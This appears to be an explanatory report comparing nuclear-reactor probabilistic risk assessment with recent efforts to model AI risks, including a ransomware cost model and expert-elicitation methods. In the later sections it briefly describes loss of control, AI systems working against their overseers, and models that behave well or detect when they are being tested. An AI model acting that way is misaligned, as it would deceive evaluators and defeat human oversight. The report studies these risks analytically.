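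In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the study with NUREG-1150, a set of PRAs for five American plants. Where data were lacking, the analysts used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. Lewis and colleagues had found the review of the earlier study inadequate, and in 1989 the Commission appointed a special committee to review the draft of NUREG-1150.

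### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight cases in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima (2011). That is about one melt per 1,900 reactor-years. The table compares this record with the Reactor Safety Study and with PRA results for three newer designs.

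| Source of the rate | One core melt per | Melts expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 20,000 reactor-years | 0.76 |
| Upper end of the study's range | 4,000 | 3.8 |
| Areva's EPR | 1.4 million | 0.011 |
| Westinghouse's AP1000 | 2 million | 0.008 |
| Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, India | 10 million | 0.0015 |
| World record, Fukushima counted as three | 1,900 | 8 |
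| World record, Fukushima counted as one | 2,500 | 6 |

The observed rate of melts is about ten times the study's central estimate. The upper end of the study's range, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, fits the record much better, since it implies a 19% chance of six or more melts. The rates claimed for newer designs are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the observed rate.

Raju asks how probable it is that the true rate is as low as the manufacturers claim. He treats every rate as equally likely beforehand and assumes that accidents strike independently. If n melts have occurred in T reactor-years, and the claimed rate λ₀ is far below the observed one, the probability that the true rate is no higher than λ₀ is approximately

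(λ₀T)^(n+1) / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λ₀T is 0.0108. If Fukushima counts as one accident, n is 6 and the probability is about 3 in a billion billion. If it counts as three, the probability is about a million times smaller. Raju prefers to count three because each reactor contributed its own operating time. That is reasonable for calculating a rate, but one tsunami struck all three reactors, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

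These tiny probabilities also depend on the assumption that the EPR is no safer than the reactors that melted down. Raju therefore tries a model in which the accident rate falls steadily as experience grows. In that model, the probability that the EPR's figure is right rises to about 1 in 100 billion, again counting Fukushima as one accident.

But Raju limits the total improvement to a factor of 50, and his result depends heavily on this limit. If today's rate were one melt in 1.4 million reactor-years after a fiftyfold improvement, the first commercial reactors would have had a rate of 1 in 28,000. Under these assumptions, the expected number of melts worldwide by 2012 would have been about 0.14. The claim fits the record only if reactors improved by much more than a factor of 50. Raju's calculation cannot rule out such an improvement for a new design, but anyone who claims it needs strong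 evidence.

Raju suggests that the industry's efforts to limit its liability for accidents are further evidence that manufacturers don't believe their own figures. If they expected only one large release in 10 million reactor-years, they would have little reason to worry about liability, because even a $100 billion accident would cost an average of only $10,000 a year per reactor. The argument has some force, but a company might reasonably want protection from a very unlikely loss that would bankrupt it.

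Other analysts find a similar gap. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one per 1,300, and says that PRA estimates are usually 10 to 100 times lower. Analysts' totals differ because there is no official list of accidents and they disagree about which reactors to include and how much melting counts as a core melt.

Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, had to assemble their own accident record from published work. They used the International Nuclear Event Scale, whose highest level is 7. They estimate that a randomly chosen five-year period has a 14% chance of including a level 7 accident somewhere in the world and a 67% chance of including one of level 4 or above. They warn that the definition of an accident is fuzzy.

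Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) argue in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* that the risk of another major accident is much greater than the industry believes. According to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by the anti-nuclear group WISE, they estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as large as Three Mile Island within ten years, one at least as large as Chernobyl within 27 and one at least as large as Fukushima within 50. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty". Their forecasts are also hard to test. Ten years without an accident as large as Three Mile Island would be only mild evidence against them, since they give that outcome a 50% chance.

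### How defenders explain the gap

Several of the reactors that melted were quite unlike the two that Rasmussen's team examined. Those at Saint-Laurent were cooled by gas, and Chernobyl's had a core built of graphite. Without them, the record has three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Greifswald and Fukushima. Over all 15,247 reactor-years, that is one accident in about 5,100. Counting every reactor-year favors the study's estimate, because many of them belong to other kinds of reactor. Even so, the estimate would give only a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that many reactor-years.

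The study's estimate fits the record better in the United States, the country it was about. A hundred reactors running for 40 years accumulate 4,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be 18%, so the single American entry on Raju's list is not very surprising.

Reactors may also have become safer as engineers learned from accidents. Rasmussen's team expected this, and warned readers not to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000. The timing of the accidents supports that expectation. Five reactors melted in roughly the first 5,100 reactor-years, up to 1989. There was one accident in the next 10,200 reactor-years, at Fukushima, so the accident rate fell tenfold.

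The true improvement could be much smaller. At the 95% confidence level, a single accident is compatible with an average of up to 4.7 accidents over that period, and at 4.7 the rate would only have halved. The comparison is also biased in favor of the later period, because that period begins just after an accident.

Defenders can also argue that Fukushima's safety equipment failed because the tsunami was larger than its designers had planned for, not by chance. On this view, the accident shows that engineers misjudged tsunamis, but is little evidence of how well PRA models pumps and valves. That is a fair diagnosis, but people near a reactor need to know the risk from all causes. Westinghouse's assessment of the AP1000 included floods, high winds and earthquakes, and concluded that they added little to the risk. Raju replies that nobody knows the frequency of extreme earthquakes and tsunamis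 well enough to support such precise totals. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues were likewise not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed a negligible share of the risk.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, objects that plant assessments also leave out the used fuel stored in pools beside the reactor. Rasmussen's team had considered used fuel and judged large releases from it unlikely.

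Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a new reactor with almost no relevant accident record. The only direct evidence left is the time it has run without an accident, which is usually short. Indian leaders called their country's reactors "impeccable" after about 335 reactor-years. By Raju's method, even 394 reactor-years without a major accident give only 33% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 reactor-years.

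### What a PRA is good for

The sociologist John Downer argues that nobody can validate probabilities as low as those PRA produces. By the rule of three, confirming the EPR's figure with 95% confidence would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt, almost 280 times the world's total by 2012. A few accidents can show that a low estimate is wrong, but no practical amount of accident-free operation can confirm it. Wellock, the regulator's own historian, makes the same point about the safety goals that American officials began to discuss around 1970. One of them limited the probability of any single kind of accident to 1 in 10 million, which would have taken generations to check.

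Lewis accepted this limitation. He replied "That's exactly right" when an interviewer on the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report asked him whether the study's findings might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were.

Much of PRA's practical value doesn't depend on its estimate of total risk. During the Reactor Safety Study, Rasmussen's team found that a problem with certain valves was the largest source of core-melt risk in one of the two reactors it studied. The problem was worth fixing whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, and by 1978 the plants with those valves had dealt with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses PRA alongside engineering judgement throughout its work.

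A risk assessment can correctly show which of two designs is safer even when its estimates of the total risk are wrong. In the earlier example, where a shared cause is behind a tenth of cooling failures, adding a third identical cooling system lowers the risk by 7%. Adding a third system of a different design, which the shared cause cannot disable, lowers it by 99%. If pipes break ten times as often as the analysts assumed, both risk estimates are ten times too low, but the different design is still far better. The comparison still depends on having the right tree. If the analysts had left out the shared cause, the two designs would have looked equally good.

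## Probabilistic risk models for AI

Two groups have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment designed a general procedure for finding hazards and giving each a rough probability. SaferAI, a research organisation, built detailed models of nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Hazards in broad bands

A reactor analyst can start from a diagram of pumps, valves and cables. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the properties of the whole AI system, because training a language model adjusts billions of numbers that do not separate into parts with their own failure rates.

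Assessors go through four categories in turn: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (what its tools, permissions and surroundings let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. This helps them avoid considering only the dangers that are already widely discussed. They also look for dangerous combinations, and for harm that could result from either a system's skill or its lack of skill. For example, a model that knows a lot of chemistry might help a poisoner, and one that knows too little might give a factory unsafe advice.

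Assessors then trace risk pathways in both directions, much as event trees run forwards from a fault and fault trees run backwards from an accident. Working forwards, they might ask who would use a model's ability to find software flaws, which systems those people would attack and who depends on those systems. Working backwards, they might start with a city that has lost its electricity and ask which capabilities and permissions could have combined to cause the outage.

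Each pathway gets a severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the suggested formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands that span whole orders of magnitude, because precise probabilities would need failure data that do not exist. Two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of three can often agree on a band. But multiplying bands increases the uncertainty. If an assessor puts the three probabilities at 10% to 100%, 1% to 10% and 0.1% to 1%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A regulator might well accept a risk at the low end of that range and forbid one at the high end.

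The procedure also requires assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, so that others can challenge them. Murray and colleagues call the procedure's choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

### A ransomware gang without AI

SaferAI modeled a few scenarios in much more detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines nine scenarios by attacker, target and method, ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state that spies on a rival. Its worked example is a ransomware gang of about ten people with about $1 million to spend. The gang attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, breaking in through a flaw in a public web application. It copies the company's data and encrypts the originals, then demands money to restore the files and keep the copies private.

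The model multiplies four risk factors:

yearly damage = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. To count the gangs, it started with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. It assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people, 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, 40% of those both copied and encrypted data, and 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

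The number of attempts was harder to estimate because criminals rarely disclose failed ones. SaferAI estimated 150 a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. It settled on 200.

It estimated the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The gang has to succeed at nine of these tactics.

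| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Break into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious commands | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Map the network | 80% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Send the data out | 90% |
| Encrypt files and disable recovery | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add about $165,000 per attack. The total is roughly $0.8 million, and the yearly damage without AI is

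10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

### From benchmark scores to damage

To include AI in the model, SaferAI connected these factors to something testers can measure, which was performance on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark.

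They then asked experts to suppose that the gang had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and to estimate each risk factor. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of the 50 combinations of ten factors and five tasks, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated everything again.

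The researchers turned each expert's answers into probability distributions and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the program picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Together, the results show how widely the yearly damage could vary.

Some of the tests are only loosely related to the factors they were used to estimate. No suitable benchmark covers persuasion or bargaining, so SaferAI estimated AI's effect on ransom negotiations from Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles provide some evidence of how well a gang can encrypt files. The experts also seem to have made mistakes. One estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same answer for the easiest task and the hardest.

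The nine experts worked only on this ransomware model. SaferAI also obtained estimates for all nine scenarios from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimates implied that the best AI of October 2025 raised the average yearly damage in seven scenarios, and that an AI system that could solve every benchmark task would raise it significantly further. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios.

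In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the modelled attackers were less dangerous with AI than without it. Claude explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its answers also had narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges excluded rare, very high values and so lowered the average, which means the apparent decrease is partly due to the method.

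The results are very uncertain. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, 90% of the simulation runs with Claude's estimates put the yearly damage with the best AI of October 2025 between $8.8 million and $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold range. The most likely value was $103 million, which is not comparable to the $102 million estimated without AI. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, while the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together.

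The model assumes that no safeguard keeps criminals from using an AI system's full abilities, and that defenders do not respond by improving their security. Both assumptions raise the estimate, while the omission of entirely new kinds of attack lowers it. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

A more basic limitation for estimating the risk of catastrophe is that the model's total of $102 million a year comes from 128 successful attacks that cost less than $1 million each on average. Even if that total rose to several billion dollars, every attack could still fall far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses are hard to estimate this way and need a separate model. SaferAI's scenarios for attacks on power companies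 are closer to the catastrophes that people fear, but all the estimates of AI's effect in those scenarios come from Claude.

### Language models as substitute experts

SaferAI used a language model because nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and experts take weeks or months to produce the estimates for one. It asked Claude for separate estimates in each of five roles, such as malware specialist and intelligence analyst. *Scalable Delphi*, a 2026 paper on the same idea, argues more generally that language models have been trained on so much technical literature that they may give useful probabilities, and do so easily enough to keep up with changing threats. ("Delphi" is a method in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's.)

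The ransomware model allowed a direct comparison between Claude's estimates and those of human experts. Claude's probabilities for each step were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the experts' estimate of how much AI increases total damage was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

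Claude also sometimes judged that an AI system that could solve a harder task would help criminals less than one that could solve only easier tasks. That makes no sense, because the prompt had explained that the more capable system could solve the easier tasks too. The human experts became less certain as they considered more advanced AI, but Claude did not.

Close agreement on the probabilities is less significant than it looks, because most of the steps already had a high chance of success without AI, which left little room to disagree. Claude's five roles also agreed more closely than the nine people did, perhaps because one model played all five. The roles share the same blind spots, like the copies of a model in the earlier examples, and adding more roles would not remove them.

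The comparison also shows only whether Claude's answers match those of experts, and nobody knows whether the experts are right. A better test, which Murray and colleagues recommend, would use questions with known answers. Until such a test is done, a language model is most useful for finding the estimates that matter most, so that people can focus on those.

### What reactors had that AI lacks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) had several advantages in nuclear power. The table compares reactors with two risks from AI, misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

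| Condition | Reactors | Misuse of AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete list of failure paths | Mostly | Only for familiar attacks | No |
| Failure data for components | Yes | Some for cyberattacks | Only for outside safeguards, if companies test them |
| Stable design | Yes | No | No |
| Known dependence between safeguards | Partly | No | No |
| No intelligent adversary | Yes, except for sabotage | No | No, if the system works against people |
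| Events to check the results | A few meltdowns | Many small attacks | Near misses only |

Reactor analysts know many of the ways a meltdown can happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that no one can clearly specify and bound the ways an AI system could fail, because it has so many uses and operates in such varied surroundings. The ways people could misuse AI are easier to specify and bound than the ways they could lose control of it. A data thief, for example, still has to get into a system, find the data and take it out, with or without AI. But SaferAI chose its misuse scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened often, so its models provide little information about attacks that only AI would make possible. A list of the ways to lose control of an AI system would have to include strategies that the system might invent.

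Data on components are best for common cybercrimes, but even these data are poor. One security company's figure for the average ransom payment is about four times another's. Victims often keep attacks secret, and attackers rarely reveal how often each step fails. For loss of control, the only components that can be tested separately are the monitors and barriers around the model.

A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, while AI developers release new models every few months. SaferAI's use of benchmarks is a sensible response, because analysts can look up a new model's score and read off the estimated risk without consulting the experts again. This stops working once models solve nearly every task, because the benchmark no longer distinguishes a very capable model from an even more capable one. Criminal activity also changes. One survey found that the average ransom payment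 rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year, and a later edition found that it had halved in another year. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling loss of control to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

Dependence between events complicates risk models even for nuclear reactors. SaferAI asks experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before, which accounts for some dependence within an attack. But one of the modellers, replying to readers of the online essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, calls the independence of the models' parameters "a limiting assumption". For instance, more criminals will attempt an attack if it becomes more profitable. Suppose that each of the four factors the model multiplies to estimate damage has an even chance of staying the same or growing tenfold. Average damage is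 then about 915 times its original level (5.5⁴) if the factors vary independently, but about 5,000 times if they always rise together.

The modeller explains that adding these links would mean asking experts for even more estimates. The number needed grows quickly, since five factors have ten pairs that might be linked and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption of independence "is rarely justified". The assumption is especially doubtful for loss of control, as the Hugging Face break-in suggested.

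An adversary causes a different problem, because it chooses where to strike. Suppose a company has three entrances, and an intruder has a 1% chance of getting through each of the first two and a 20% chance of getting through the third. An intruder who picks an entrance at random succeeds about 7% of the time, but one who knows the weakest entrance succeeds 20% of the time. Past crimes give analysts some idea of what criminals want and what resources they have. Analysts have no such record for an AI system that works against people, and such a system might also behave well in the tests that supply their data. Loss of control can also happen without an adversary, since a system could do great harm through a misunderstanding. In that case, the list of failure paths has to include every misunderstanding that could do such harm.

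Probabilistic risk assessments of reactors could at least be compared with a handful of meltdowns. SaferAI similarly compared its ransomware model with recorded ransom payments. If the world's roughly 3,000 ransomware criminals all earned as much as those in the model, victims would pay about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million recorded for 2024. This gives some support to the model's estimates without AI, but ransoms account for only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the comparison doesn't test the estimates of AI's contribution.

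AI's effect on common crimes is also testable in principle. As Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper, a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage is wrong if yearly losses do not change. But such tests are hard to carry out because damage estimates vary widely and incident records often omit whether the attackers used AI. Once nearly all attackers use it, nobody will be able to observe what they would have achieved without it.

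Risk estimates for rarer catastrophes are far harder to check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The figure rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. By the rule of three, ruling out a steady 1.5% yearly chance would take about 200 years without such an epidemic.

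Misuse therefore partly meets some of the conditions, mainly for crimes that are already common, while loss of control meets almost none. A probabilistic risk assessment of loss of control can still help people compare safeguards, but the total probability it gives would depend mostly on the judgement of whoever supplied the inputs.

### Disputes over scope and validation

The paper by Jackson and colleagues grew out of a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and policy, and some of its contributors had worked on the models by SaferAI and Wisakanto's group. They could not name an agreed best method. It remains an open question how much of the range of risks a set of models should cover and how finely each model should divide its scenario.

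More detailed scenarios make each estimate easier to give but cover fewer possible events. SaferAI often narrowed its scenarios to make them more accurate, so the results of its nine models cannot be added up to give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Broader questions would cover more events, but the modeller who replied to readers worries that experts would then picture very different events while appearing to answer the same question.

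Another group, also led by Jackson, models the system as a whole instead of following particular attacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on its causes. The network can include the defenders' measures and is meant to estimate whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as pausing a model's release. But an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and a standard network cannot represent a cycle in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

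These approaches would be hard to compare even if they studied the same danger, because one gives its result in dollars per year, another as the chance of crossing a limit, and a third as a broad band. It is also unclear what would count as passing a test. Workshop participants doubted that benchmarks could settle this, because models may detect that they are being tested and developers may train them to score well. Records of real incidents can't simply replace benchmarks, because companies have reasons to publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures.

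Supporters of quantification reply that the same objections applied to risk models of nuclear reactors. The essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that an adviser to the Reactor Safety Study asked whether anyone should "undertake such a study till we really know how". Because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could find specific errors. This is a good argument for publishing such models, but a weaker one for trusting their overall risk estimates.

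*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events, such as aviation's rule on single failures. Touzet and colleagues would like similar guarantees for AI but think these will require new kinds of systems, because developers cannot inspect today's models well enough to prove that they will never do certain things.

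### What Europe requires and what developers publish

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories that provide the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling (Measure 3.3) and, separately, risk estimation. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

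According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. Specialists do not agree on a definition either, so each company has to decide what the phrase means. One company might describe a few scenarios in words while another simulates thousands of attacks, and a regulator would struggle to show that either fell short.

The large developers' safety frameworks mostly set limits on capabilities. For example, a company tests whether its model can give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it can. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate risk, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were largely limited to measuring capabilities. Such tests can show that a model can help with an attack, but not how many people would try one, how often they would succeed or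 how much harm they would do.

The epidemic forecast estimates the probability of a catastrophe, but it came from a survey of outside experts. Evan Hubinger works for a developer, but his figure of more than 10% is his own opinion, not the result of a company risk model. A developer that published a full model would give its critics many numbers to dispute, and might face awkward questions if it released a product despite a high estimate. But without a published model, outsiders cannot tell how much risk the company thinks its safeguards remove, or how much it is willing to accept.

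## Expert judgement about reactors and about AI

Reactor analysts can test pumps and valves, but nobody has tested a full-sized reactor's containment building by deliberately melting the core. NUREG-1150, the 1990 assessment of five American plants, used expert judgement where data were lacking. This meant deciding whom to ask, how to word the questions and what to do when the experts disagreed. Forecasters of AI catastrophe face the same decisions with far less data.

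### How NUREG-1150 questioned its experts

The project's first attempt relied mainly on in-house experts and its own staff, and outside reviewers strongly criticised the result. Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt describe the second attempt in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*. The project recruited about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who supplied about 1,000 probability distributions. Each distribution gave the possible values of an unknown quantity and how likely they were.

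The organisers wanted experts with differing opinions, because a panel drawn from one school of thought will look more certain than the field is. They also trained the experts before questioning them. People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer usually miss more than one time in ten, and practice on questions with known answers shows them this overconfidence. The expert training described in *Formal Expert Judgement* (Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin, 2005) includes exercises and work on biases.

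Interviewers then helped the experts break large questions into smaller ones. To judge whether a containment building would burst, for instance, an expert can separately estimate the peak pressure inside it and the pressure its walls could withstand. Experiments may inform either estimate even if nobody has seen the whole accident. Each expert answered in a separate session, which kept a confident colleague from swaying the others, and the project recorded their reasons. A reviewer can use these to tell whether two experts disagree about physics or understood the question differently.

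Finally, the project averaged the experts' distributions with equal weight. If one expert gives a failure a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, the average is 10.5%. The square-root method that the Reactor Safety Study used for its control rods would give 4.5%. Averaging reflects the pessimist's concern more strongly, but it also lets a single extreme answer dominate the result.

Earthquake specialists had a similar problem in the 1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used panels of experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their averages differed considerably. A committee led by Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, attributed the difference more to procedure than to geology. In its 1997 guidance, the committee recommended that whoever runs a study represent the range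 of views among informed specialists, which may take more than a mechanical average. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its guidance on expert judgement about nuclear waste to be largely consistent with these recommendations.

Reviewers received the second round of NUREG-1150 much better than the first, and *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* counts the formal process among the study's major contributions. But the reviewers could judge only whether the work was careful. Many of the 1,000 distributions described conditions inside a melting reactor, so nobody could check them against the facts.

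The regulator still uses the method. Xing and Morrow (2024) write in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* that expert judgement is often needed when data are sparse or do not apply, uncertainty is great, or a problem is too complex to model accurately. All of these conditions apply to estimating the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Weighting experts by their record

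If all experts get equal weight, a careless expert counts as much as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed an alternative called the classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest and some calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Those who do better on the calibration questions get more weight. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the weight combines a calibration score and an information score.

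For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, then out of 20 true answers, on average one will be below the lowest value, nine will be in each of the two middle intervals and one will be above the highest.

Suppose that Ben's true answers fall five in each interval. His ranges from 5% to 95% should have contained about 18 of the 20 answers, but they contained only ten. To measure the mismatch, let s be the share of answers that fell in an interval, p the expected share and N the number of questions. The measure is

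2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. For Ben it is

40 × (0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)) ≈ 20.4

If Ben's probabilities had been right, the chance of a mismatch at least this large would be about 1 in 7,000, based on a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That chance, 0.00014, is his calibration score.

The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "somewhere between zero and a billion" is well calibrated but useless. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads the probability evenly over all plausible answers. Halving the width of every range raises the score by roughly 0.7. Each expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, scaled so that all the weights add up to 100%. The example below uses invented experts.

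| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 46% |
| Clara | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Ben | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.03% |

Clara gets slightly more weight than Anna because her ranges are narrower and her calibration is still acceptable. Ben's ranges are the narrowest, but they miss the true value so often that he gets almost no weight. Organisers can set a minimum calibration score, which would exclude him. If Anna's answers imply a 10% chance that a pump seal will fail within an hour, Clara's imply 20% and Ben's imply 1%, the weighted estimate is 15%. Equal weights would give 10%.

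In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two ways of weighting in 33 studies. Cooke's method beat equal weights in all but one study when they scored the combined estimates on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Robert Clemen had already objected that in comparisons of this kind, an expert who is lucky on the calibration questions gets a high weight, and the same luck then makes the weighted estimate look accurate. When Clemen set the weights without some of the questions and scored the estimates on those, in a smaller set of studies, he found no clear advantage for Cooke's method.

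Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. Cooke's method scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, the chance of that happening in so many studies would be about 1 in 1,000. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back questions.

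This is reasonable evidence that weighting helps with questions much like the calibration questions, but it shows little about rare events. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect only one answer to fall in each outer interval, so the test can barely check a claim about a 1 in 20 chance, let alone a one in a million chance. Organisers may also have reasons other than accuracy to prefer equal weights. Joint European and American studies of reactor accidents used equal weights so that panels would represent different interests equally.

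### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar for global disasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics up to two years ahead. The rest were experts on nuclear war, disease, AI and other dangers. Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and could win prizes for good reasoning, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

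The institute could not base prizes on the accuracy of forecasts for 2100, because the wait would be too long and nobody could collect a prize after human extinction. For dates after 2030 it therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other participants' forecasts and are rewarded for getting close. The method assumes that careful thought brings people nearer to the truth, so a participant's own best estimate is also the best prediction of another careful person's answer.

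The tournament's threshold was far above the working definition of a catastrophe. Forecasters estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and of extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000. The table shows their median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
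| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is eight times as high. The two groups differ much less on how likely such a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests a probability of about a quarter for experts and about a sixth for superforecasters. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe.

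Those who gave low estimates argued that people would defend themselves, that nobody would give AI control over critical systems, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Those who gave high estimates replied that there were many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They also thought companies would hand over critical systems because it would be efficient.

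According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that discussion would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until both groups settled on good predictions, but that did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

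In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, since no result would prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants give more mundane explanations: hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for a reply, and too little time to read up on unfamiliar subjects.

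The mix of participants may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has made AI one of its main concerns, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

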